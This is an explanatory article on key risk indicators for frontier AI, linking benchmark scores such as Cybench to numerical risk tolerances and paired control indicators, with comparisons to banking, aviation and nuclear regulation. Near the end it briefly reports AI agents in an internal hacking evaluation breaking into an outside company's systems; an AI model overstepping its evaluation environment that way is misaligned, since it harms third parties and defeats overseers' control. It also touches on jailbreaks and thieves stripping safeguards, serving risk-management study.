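# Key risk indicators that link AI evaluation scores to risk tolerances

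## What evaluation scores measure and what risk means

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable signal that an organisation tracks as a proxy for the level of a risk. The term comes from finance and business management. Since 2024, researchers who study risk management have proposed using KRIs for advanced AI. An AI model's test result would serve as a proxy for a level of real-world risk, which the developer would compare with a risk tolerance, a stated limit that the risk must not exceed. Linking the test result to the limit requires a model of how harm would occur, with figures for the number of attackers and attempts, the chances of success and the damage.

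Suppose a new AI model solves 24 of the 40 security puzzles in Cybench, a public hacking test, and its developer has to decide whether to release it. The score of 60% shows how the model compares with earlier ones that took the same test, and the solved puzzles show which techniques it can use. The score helps much less with the release decision, because the damage depends on facts outside the test. These include how many criminal groups would use the model, how many of them could have carried out their attacks without it, and how often each would attack. The damage also depends on the target's defenses. The puzzles don't change while the model works on them, whereas a company under attack may have security staff, monitoring and backups. Finally, the harm varies with the target, since a break-in at a corner shop does less harm than one at a hospital network.

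The same evaluation score is compatible with very different levels of risk. In a made-up example, ten groups each make five attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, one attempt in 25 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $10 million. Expected damage is 10 × 5 × 0.04 × $10 million, or $20 million a year. After the release of a model that scores 60% on an evaluation, two more groups join in, each group makes eight attempts a year, and one attempt in 20 succeeds. Expected damage rises to 12 × 8 × 0.05 × $10 million, or $48 million. If better defences held the success rate to one in 100, the same number of attempts would cause expected damage of $9.6 million.

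### Risk, baseline and uplift

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as writing malware or planning the production of a pathogen. Many of these evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which testers score different models in the same way, usually automatically and at low cost. Other evaluations need people. In red-teaming, experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and in an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, rate red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive, but both are expensive and their results go out of date when the model does. Mostly for these practical reasons, work on key risk indicators (KRIs) for AI has so far relied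 on benchmarks.

Risk has a more exact meaning in safety engineering than in ordinary speech. Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition, which the AI literature still uses, splits risk into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 similarly combines the probability of harm with its severity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, follow this tradition and distinguish a hazard, which is a source of risk, from harm, which is the bad outcome once it has happened. A dangerous capability is a hazard, so on their account a capability score is an input to a risk estimate, not the estimate itself. Risk is expressed in dollars per year or as the yearly chance of a given number of deaths, while a benchmark score is expressed as a percentage of tasks.

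A score is an imperfect measure even of capability, because success on one benchmark may depend on several capabilities at once. Estimating risk from a score requires inferring what the model can do in general from the tasks it solved, and then inferring what people will do with those capabilities.

Much of the risk in a typical scenario exists without AI. For example, criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models could write them. Baseline risk is the risk in a scenario when attackers get no useful help from AI. Murray and colleagues estimate it from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, followed by a review by a specialist in the field. Uplift is the change in risk when attackers have an AI model of a given capability. In the made-up case above, the baseline is $20 million a year and the uplift in total risk is $28 million. Researchers also use "uplift" for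 a change in a single value of the calculation, such as the rise in the success rate from 4% to 5%. It helps to check which meaning an author intends, because a small change in one value can accompany a large change in total risk. Here, the success rate rises by one percentage point, but expected damage more than doubles because the numbers of groups and attempts also grow.

The concepts of baseline and uplift apply better to misuse of AI than to loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct an AI system. The risk of losing control does not exist without AI, so there is no baseline to subtract.

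### If-then rules in company frameworks

In 2023 AI companies began publishing policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared that year, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk or other measures. Companies have usually chosen capabilities, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

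A capability threshold is a level of model capability at which a developer has said it will require certain safeguards. Writers on the subject call these rules "if-then" commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen, the developer must put named safeguards in place before it goes ahead. These might be stronger protection against model theft, or filters on what users can ask and what the model can answer.

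There are good reasons to base the rule on capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares capability thresholds with limits on training compute and limits on risk itself. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure and forecast. The EU AI Act uses it to place general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the class that may pose "systemic risk". But compute is a very rough guide to risk, so it is useful only as a first filter. A limit on risk itself would be the ideal trigger if risk estimates were reliable. The paper therefore recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and use explicit limits on risk to help set those thresholds.

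Risk-management researchers criticize this practice because the company tests a capability but never estimates the risk. Without that estimate, nobody knows how far the safeguards reduce the risk, so nobody can show that they are enough. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make roughly this argument in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In the made-up example, suppose that the safeguards remove half of the uplift, so that expected damage falls from $48 million to $34 million a year. That is enough if the limit is $40 million but not if it is $30 million. A developer that knows only that its model passed a threshold and that the prescribed safeguards are running knows neither the remaining expected damage nor the limit.

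Capability thresholds can be too strict or too lax. Koessler and colleagues (2024) observed that companies setting them seemed mostly to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and hardly to ask how likely that was. A threshold set this way may be too strict, for instance where attackers cannot get access to the model or where society has strengthened its defences. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) worry in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that, without a stated tolerance, risk can instead creep up from one model to the next while the safeguards fall further behind. Testing capabilities one at a time can also miss the risk they pose in combination. A model's skill at finding software flaws might be of little concern alone, but of much more concern if the model can also write convincing messages to a company's staff.

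The Frontier Model Forum argues that risk estimates for AI are not yet good enough to build rules on. Aviation regulators can cap the rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has a thin historical record, its failures may be of new kinds, and its interactions with society are hard to model. This is a fair description of the estimates, but a developer who sets a capability threshold has already made one. The developer has judged, at least tacitly, that the risk below the threshold is acceptable and that the named safeguards make the risk above it acceptable too. Campos and colleagues point out that developers who do this set a risk tolerance implicitly, which makes it hard for outsiders to see. A rough written estimate can at least be corrected. Murray and colleagues note in their methodology that if a risk model predicts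 a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses do not change, its makers know that they have to review it.

### Where key risk indicators come from

Banks have to manage operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems or from outside events. Fraud counts, and so does a computer breakdown. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Sound Practices for the Management and Supervision of Operational Risk* (2003) gave banks and their supervisors an early set of principles for the task. The committee's current guidelines, in the chapter *Operational risk* (2026), ask a bank's board to approve a statement of how much operational risk the bank will take on, with boundaries or indicators that allow staff to monitor it. (The banking vocabulary differs slightly from the one in AI. For the Basel Committee, risk tolerance is the permitted variation around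 a chosen "risk appetite". In the AI papers it is the limit itself.)

Enterprise risk management applies the same thinking to all of a company's main risks. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) is a guide to KRIs written for COSO, a private-sector body in the United States that issues guidance on risk management and internal control. It describes a KRI as a metric that gives an early signal of rising exposure. In one example, the managers of a chain of family buffet restaurants fear a fall in revenue. Families eat out less when they have less money to spare, and the managers have found that customer numbers begin to drop when petrol prices rise fast or look likely to stay high. So they watch forecasts of local petrol prices and the trend in oil futures. When prices are climbing, they change their marketing to promote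 cheaper meals before customer numbers fall. More generally, the guide advises managers to decide in advance what level of each indicator will trigger action.

Beasley and colleagues also recommend finding good indicators by starting from a loss that has already happened, working backwards through the intermediate events to the root cause, and looking for something measurable along the way. The closer the indicator is to the root cause, the more time it leaves to act.

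Campos and colleagues applied this approach to AI. In their framework, a KRI is a measurable proxy for risk with a threshold attached. The most important KRI is the model's capability, but signals from outside the company can also serve, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime. In an example they label fictional, a developer whose model reaches 60% on Cybench must maintain a specified level of information security, so that the chance of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% per year. The security level is a key control indicator, a measure of how well the safeguards work. The capability threshold and the required security level form an ordinary if-then commitment. Campos and colleagues add the limit on risk, which others can use to judge the safeguard.

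Key risk indicators for AI keep the proxy and the preset trigger used in business, but they lack the same evidence behind the proxy. Restaurant managers can compare past petrol prices with past takings to see whether the two move together. Almost nobody has comparable data on harm from AI, so the AI researchers ask specialists to judge what a score implies. The people at risk are also different, since a restaurant chain's indicators protect the chain's own earnings, while a developer's would have to protect the public.

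Beasley and colleagues caution that in-house experts tend to favour metrics they already use over better ones that would need new analysis. Touzet and colleagues find something similar in AI, where the choice of what to quantify has depended more on which measurements exist than on which scenarios matter most.

### The main papers

The proposal took shape over about eighteen months. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued for explicit limits on risk in June 2024. Campos and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, set out the framework with KRIs in February 2025. In March, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) described a pilot in which a handful of cybersecurity experts used benchmark results to estimate probabilities for one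 step of one attack. SaferAI published three linked papers in December 2025. Touzet and colleagues drew lessons from five industries, including nuclear power and aviation. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues set out a six-step procedure, and their cyber report applied it to nine kinds of attack.

All of these papers except the first come largely from one organisation, so their agreement is weak evidence that the method works, though the cyber report has outside co-authors, including people at Cisco, RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. Murray and colleagues advise its readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers yet.

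## Stating how much risk is acceptable

A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that a society or an organisation will accept, expressed as the probability of a given harm over a given period. In the fictional Cybench example, the tolerance is a less than 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage, and the score of 60% is the capability threshold. The tolerance can stay the same for years while the capability threshold moves. For example, if companies and hospitals improve their defences, a developer could release a more capable model at the same level of risk. Several writers, including Koessler and colleagues, call a risk tolerance a "risk threshold".

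### Two ways to write the limit

Campos and colleagues prefer a tolerance with numbers for both probability and severity, like the $500 million limit above. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They regard this as a short-term solution until researchers get better at estimating severity.

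A limit in words is easier to write but harder to apply. A ten-minute power cut in one town and a week-long national blackout both involve damage to critical infrastructure, and it's unclear whether the limit covers both. The yearly figure can also mislead. At 10% per year, the chance of at least one such event within five years is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, about 41%. Campos and colleagues offer the 10% figure as an illustration and don't recommend it.

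Campos and colleagues describe the version with two numbers as probability times severity, but their examples limit the probability of a loss of at least a certain size, which is a different rule. Suppose model A creates a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss, and model B creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a $5 billion loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year in both cases (0.01 × $500 million and 0.001 × $5 billion), so a limit on expected loss treats the models alike. Under a limit of "1% per year for losses of $500 million or more", model A uses the whole allowance and model B uses a tenth of it. Model B would still comply if it became ten times as likely to cause its $5 billion loss, which would raise its expected loss to $50 million a year.

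Which rule is better depends on how much worse one huge loss is than many smaller ones. A limit on expected loss treats one loss of $5 billion and ten of $500 million as equally bad. A limit with a single cut-off ignores how far a loss exceeds the cut-off. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, at least for deaths, and may plot them as a line on a graph of frequency against number of deaths. A developer could do the same with money by adding a second limit of, say, 0.05% per year for losses of $5 billion or more, in which case model A would still only just comply and model B would not.

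### Limits in other industries

The US Federal Aviation Administration limits aircraft failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues calculate that this is one catastrophic failure in about 114,155 years of non-stop flying by a single aircraft.

Nuclear regulators often use more than one limit. In the UK, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". In industries with two such limits, companies must usually make any risk in between "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals distinguish between risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and risk to the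 population within 50 miles. The commission uses these goals to judge whether plants need new general safety requirements, so the goals affect operators mainly through the resulting rules.

Koessler and colleagues found little general guidance on how to choose such numbers. Some regulators have looked at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may explain why many use the same limit of one in a million per year for the death of an individual. Limits for disasters vary far more. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. A developer borrowing a limit for AI could therefore justify very different numbers, depending on which precedent it chose.

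A cost-benefit analysis would be more systematic, but few regulators have attempted one. Maritime regulators did, by taking aviation's ratio of benefit to risk, with airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying it to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because company revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

Whoever sets a risk limit for AI also has to decide what period and area it covers. Aviation counts risk per flight hour and nuclear power per reactor-year. A twelve-month period would fit an AI company's business cycle, but a group using a model to develop a biological weapon may need several years, in which case the harm would fall outside the period. The area is also difficult to define, because a nuclear regulator can draw a circle around a plant, but an AI-assisted cyberattack can hit a target anywhere in the world.

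### Dividing up the allowance

A numerical tolerance can serve as a "risk budget". In the framework of Campos and colleagues, a developer may take on risk up to the tolerance and divides that total among the capabilities it wants to develop. A company that concentrates on coding might allot much of its budget to the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and leave less for other risks. Campos and colleagues want experts to guide the division and consider the expected benefits of each capability.

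The more separate risk limits there are, the lower each one has to be to keep the total the same. US rules for rocket launches once set limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is over three times as high as each old one, but Koessler and colleagues point out that the total permitted risk hardly changed, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

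The same problem arises between companies. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% yearly allowance for the same kind of catastrophe, each uses all of it, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each developer would have to stay at about 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all ten models had the same weakness and one criminal group exploited it in all of them at once, the catastrophes would coincide and the total risk could be as low as 1%. If no two catastrophes could happen in the same year, the total would be 10%. Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, so somebody would have to divide that risk among the developers. A single company can't do this well, because its fair share depends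 on how many rivals it has and how much risk they take.

### Total risk or added risk

Cyberattacks and biological attacks can happen without AI, so a limit could apply to the total risk or only to the part that AI adds. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the added part for such risks. They want it stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

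The difficulty is choosing the baseline, which might be the world without AI, the world with the AI models already on the market, or the world with competitors' models but without the company's own. In a made-up case, attacks without AI cause $20 million in expected damage a year, and each new model may add up to $5 million to the level at the time of its release. After six releases, the expected damage could reach $50 million even if every developer complied. If the baseline stayed at $20 million, a second release that added the full $5 million would break the limit.

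The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". It also gives reasons against a fixed baseline. A developer that keeps to an old standard may fall behind while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

Companies' approaches still differed when the Forum reviewed its members' policies in June 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model before safeguards. Microsoft measured what a model added to currently available tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI could adjust its required safeguards if another company had released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it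 had to acknowledge the change publicly.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call comparison with existing models a "slippery slope". They worry most about open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw one after release, so each would permanently raise the baseline for the next. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in counting competitors' expected models in the baseline, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A limit on added risk is still useful for a single release decision, because a company can't control what is already available. But it can't prevent total risk from rising with successive releases unless the baseline is fixed or total risk is also limited.

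### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend three steps for turning a limit on risk into a capability threshold. A company first chooses the limit. It then builds risk models of how an AI model's capabilities could lead to harm, and may start with a few important scenarios. Finally, it looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. Suppose the limit is $40 million in expected damage a year, and specialists expect $35 million from a model that scores 40% on a benchmark and $48 million from one that scores 60%. The capability threshold would lie between those two scores.

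Stating limits in deaths or dollars lets a company compare risks across areas and put its safety effort where it reduces the most harm. Without a common measure, a company that sets capability thresholds may accept far more risk in one area than in another without noticing. A limit chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has a finished model to sell, that the risk is acceptable. Because the limit doesn't specify which safeguards to use, companies also have a reason to look for cheaper and better ones.

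The main objection is again that risk estimates are unreliable, partly because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which is easier when the risk is so uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors to judge different steps of an attack, so that each has less influence over the final estimate.

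For these reasons, they want limits on risk to "inform" decisions without determining them. When an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to run further tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. A company could also keep a capability threshold that the estimates suggest is too high if the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates.

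That last exception defeats much of the limit's purpose. Estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that a company can nearly always find a reason to distrust them, which brings back the motivated reasoning that a limit chosen in advance should prevent. Campos and colleagues propose a stricter framework, in which a developer must put development on hold if it can't achieve the safeguards needed to stay within its tolerance. But a bad estimate can then halt useful work. Requiring the developer to notify a regulator with a veto seems a better compromise, because the people who want to release the model don't get to decide whether to believe the estimate.

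### A survey of experts

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, August 2025) reports experts' views on what role thresholds for AI should play and who should set them. The survey took place in September and October 2024. The researchers, from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 268 members of an OECD network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379, 166 took part and 116 completed the survey. Participants rated 98 statements about different types of threshold on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

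| Statement, in shortened form | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| If a system exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before deployment | 1.49 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within the thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
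| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| A strict rule should apply when a system exceeds a risk threshold | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The respondents clearly wanted risk limits to inform deployment decisions, but they were much less enthusiastic about using them to set capability thresholds, the main use that Koessler and colleagues recommend. People in the private sector were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk (−0.08), while everyone else was mildly in favour (0.70). Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, so this comparison rests on a small group. Support for numerical thresholds was not strong either, as almost a third of respondents neither agreed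 nor disagreed that thresholds should be quantitative or at least be expressed as numerical ranges.

The results only weakly support the approach as a whole. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have suggested that they are. Schuett also co-authored Koessler and colleagues' paper, and several of the survey's statements closely match its recommendations. The survey is more informative about who should set thresholds, because it offered respondents several competing answers. Respondents firmly rejected leaving the decision to companies, even for a transitional period.

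### Who should choose the limit

Campos and colleagues reported in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they describe. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report roughly indicates the severity that concerns its members: severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It doesn't pair this severity with a maximum probability, which a tolerance also requires.

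Developers have a practical case for continuing with capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief calls them an "effective compromise" between limits on training compute and limits on risk, but acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after its release. The weak point is judging whether safeguards are sufficient once a model has crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's policy, the test is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which outsiders can't check without a stated limit. The Forum accepts that companies shouldn't settle this alone, and says that decisions about acceptable risk need public discussion and suitable governance structures.

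Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose setting "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than waiting for reliable risk estimates, with a margin of safety for whatever the tests miss. If a company's red line is the ability of a human expert, for instance, the threshold might be halfway to that level, especially for an open-weight model. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model would cross the proposed threshold if it were substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. They also argue that some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can get around safeguards or remove them by further training. Where tests produce a numerical range for uplift, a developer could compare the upper end of the range with the limit.

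Such thresholds may block models that pose little danger. Raman and colleagues accept that a novice's access to knowledge about weapons may be tolerable if the novice has almost no chance of obtaining the materials. They choose the cautious threshold anyway, because nobody can estimate that chance reliably. This is reasonable for irreversible harms, but it leaves the size of the safety margin unknown. Half of an expert's ability might carry almost none of the risk or most of it, depending on which steps of an attack are hardest. Their template for stating a tolerance also leaves the percentages for others to fill in.

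They do argue clearly that regulators should set the acceptable severity of harm, and that developers should have to show that their models stay within the limits. Companies can't make the choice alone, because countries and institutions differ in the risks they can bear. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one. A 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already moved in this direction by asking developers to state the conditions under which they would not proceed.

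In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over the public's role in deciding how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. But he thought that technologists in a democracy should only quantify the risk, and he regarded rule by technical experts as a sign of autocracy. Khlaaf and West argue that companies now use fears of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks to justify weaker limits, above all for military AI. They want AI in defence and critical infrastructure to meet the standards that already apply to other safety-critical systems.

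The charge doesn't seem to apply to everyone who works on limits for AI. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to set them, and Campos and colleagues say the choice should go through a democratic process. They disagree with Khlaaf and West about what should happen before regulators act. Campos and colleagues want developers to publish a tolerance in the meantime and consult the public about it. Legislators could then at least see the number and reject it. But a company would have good reason to choose a high tolerance, which could become the default simply because it came first.

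Khlaaf and West's argument is stronger where an AI system has a definite purpose. An engineer can compare a targeting system with existing military safety standards because its use and possible failures are reasonably clear. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and existing standards set no obvious limit on the help it might give a criminal. Starr's division of labour is also harder to maintain than it sounds. As Raman and colleagues point out, people may tolerate quite different levels of risk depending on whether analysts measure lives lost or quality of life, so the technologist who picks the unit makes part of the public's decision.

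## Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

To meet a risk tolerance, engineers need to know how secure the computers that hold the model must be and how many harmful requests the filters must stop. Campos and colleagues derive these targets from the tolerance by pairing each threshold on a key risk indicator (KRI) with a threshold on a key control indicator (KCI), which measures how well safeguards are working. The developer's risk tolerance and KRI threshold together determine the minimum KCI threshold.

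The rule is R(k, c) ≤ T, where k is the AI model's score, c is the level of control, R is the risk model's estimate of the yearly risk that remains under those controls, and T is the tolerance. In the Cybench example, which Campos and colleagues call "illustrative" and "fictional", k is 60%, c is "cyber security level 3", and T is a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage. They add in a footnote that such links are still hard to establish with current methods.

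### An invented example

Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance that its model will lead to a major cyberattack that would not have happened otherwise. In this invented example, the chance without safeguards is 0.8% for a model that scores 40% on some benchmark, 2% for one that scores 60% and 5% for one that scores 80%. The tolerance, T, is 1%. Let R(k, c) be the risk from a model that scores k when safeguards stop a share c of misuse. If the risk falls in proportion to the misuse stopped, then R(k, c) = R(k, 0) × (1 − c), and the smallest c that keeps the risk within the tolerance is 1 − T / R(k, 0).

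| Score | Yearly risk without safeguards | Share of misuse that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8% | 0 |
| 60% | 2% | 50% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% |

Any two of the evaluation score, the strength of the safeguards and the risk tolerance determine the third. If the best available safeguards stop half of all misuse, the developer can't release a model that scores above 60% without exceeding its tolerance. Campos and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because few safeguards exist for the most serious risks and capability is the main thing a developer can vary. If the developer releases the model that scores 80% with the same safeguards, it accepts a yearly risk of 2.5%, even if its published tolerance is lower.

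The pairing is only as reliable as the risk estimate. If the true yearly risk at a score of 60% is 6% rather than 2%, the safeguards must stop 83% of misuse instead of 50%. A developer whose safeguards stopped only 50% would run a yearly risk of 3%, three times its tolerance, while both of its indicators showed compliance. If it couldn't tell which estimate was right, it would have to plan for 83%. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously demonstrate that a given KCI threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

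One of their suggestions is to design the benchmark around the risk. Experts could work out which cybersecurity tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Making those tasks the benchmark would remove some of the guesswork about what a score means in the real world, though the ten-point estimate would still depend on the experts' judgement.

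The invented example also assumes that the misuse the safeguards stop is as dangerous as the misuse they miss. That is unlikely, since skilled and persistent attackers are the most likely to get around a filter and probably also to do serious damage. If the safeguards stop half of the attempts, but those attempts carry only a fifth of the risk, the 2% falls to 1.6% and the developer is still over its limit. So c has to be the share of the risk that the safeguards remove, which is much harder to measure than the share of harmful requests they stop.

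The risk at a given score can change even if the model stays the same, so Campos and colleagues want developers to monitor outside indicators too, including improvements in tools and "scaffolding" (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps). If outside changes raised the risk at a score of 60% from 2% to 4%, the required c would rise from 50% to 75%. A developer that only repeated its benchmark would see no reason to strengthen its controls.

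### Containment, deployment and assurance

A key control indicator (KCI) lets a developer decide how much protection it needs before choosing safeguards, and expresses the combined effect of several safeguards as one number. Campos and colleagues want KCIs for three types of safeguard, each of which poses a different measurement problem.

Containment measures control access to the model, mostly by preventing theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. Campos and colleagues would use a continuous measure where possible. Otherwise they would use the security levels developed at RAND, a research institute, which reflect how hard it would be for different kinds of attacker to steal the model. Outside auditors would have to confirm the level. However, an auditor can much more easily check that the prescribed locks and procedures are in place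 than estimate how often they would stop a capable intelligence service, because serious attempts at theft are rare and a successful one may go unnoticed. A security level also isn't a probability, so somebody has to estimate how much risk "level 3" removes before it can go into the condition.

Deployment measures limit what people can do with a model after its release. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities. A developer could measure how easily users can get around the model's refusals, or "jailbreak" it, by its score on a jailbreak benchmark or by the number of jailbroken interactions per month. A benchmark contains only the jailbreaks its makers knew or could generate, whereas attackers keep inventing new ones. The monthly count covers only the jailbreaks the developer detects, so it may fall because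 safeguards improved or because detection got worse.

Assurance processes are meant to provide positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm won't cause it. They matter most for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. As one indicator, Campos and colleagues suggest the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer to a given standard of accuracy. It is hard to say what percentage would be enough, because the dangerous behaviour might depend on the components that nobody understands. According to Campos and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models as of early 2025.

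Good performance on one type of control can't always make up for weakness in another. Suppose the 5% risk at a score of 80% consists of 3.5 percentage points from people using the developer's service and 1.5 points from people using a stolen copy. A thief can remove the filters, so even perfect filters would leave a risk of 1.5%, above the 1% tolerance. Filters that stop 90% of the risk from the service and security that prevents 60% of the risk from theft would leave 0.35% + 0.6%, or 0.95%, which is below the tolerance. The fictional Cybench example has a similar gap because its only control is information security, which would not stop a criminal with an ordinary account.

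### Before, during and after training

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, including modeling the risks, setting the tolerance and choosing the paired thresholds. Developers can also predict which KRI thresholds the new model will cross by using scaling laws, which are observed relationships between training compute and model performance. Strong information security takes a long time to build, so a developer that waits for the test results may have a finished model and no adequate way to protect it. Commercial pressure to lower the requirement is also greatest just before a release.

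During training, the developer measures the KRIs and looks for risks missing from the risk model. Campos and colleagues want these tests to give an upper bound on the model's abilities, with testers trying as hard to draw them out as a real attacker would. The developer should repeat the tests after a set increase in training compute and at fixed intervals, because new tools and techniques can improve a model after its training has ended. After release, records of how people use the model can provide indicators closer to actual harm, and real incidents may show that the original estimates were too optimistic.

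One of the main differences between AI and aviation is that AI needs controls before release, whereas an aircraft is dangerous only once it flies. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now describes its protections by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*, with isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

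A risk register would record, for each risk, the responsible person, the current KRIs and KCIs, the required pairings, the risk before and after safeguards, and a plan with deadlines and resources. In the invented example, the entry for a model scoring 60% would show a risk of 2% before safeguards, a required control level of 50% and an expected remaining risk of 1%. If the measured control level were only 40%, the remaining risk would be 1.2%, and the developer would have to halt development until the control level reached 50%.

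### What the companies' frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) compared company practice with this scheme in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. A score of 0% means a framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% that it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% that it meets the highest possible standard.

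Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Its lowest score would have been 39%, for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers tolerances and paired thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance practices from other industries but that good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

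| Part of the scheme | Scores |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, the rest below 10% |
| KRI thresholds in words | Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI 50%, Google DeepMind 25% |
| KRI thresholds in numbers | Eight companies at 10% or below |
| Monitoring of risk outside the company | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25%, the rest 10% or below |
| Containment KCIs in words | G42 90%, Google DeepMind and Meta 75%, OpenAI lowest at 10% |
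| Deployment KCIs in words | OpenAI 75%, Anthropic 50%, Meta 10% |
| Deployment KCIs in numbers | No company above 10% |
| Assurance KCIs | OpenAI 50%, Google DeepMind 25%, eight companies at 0% |
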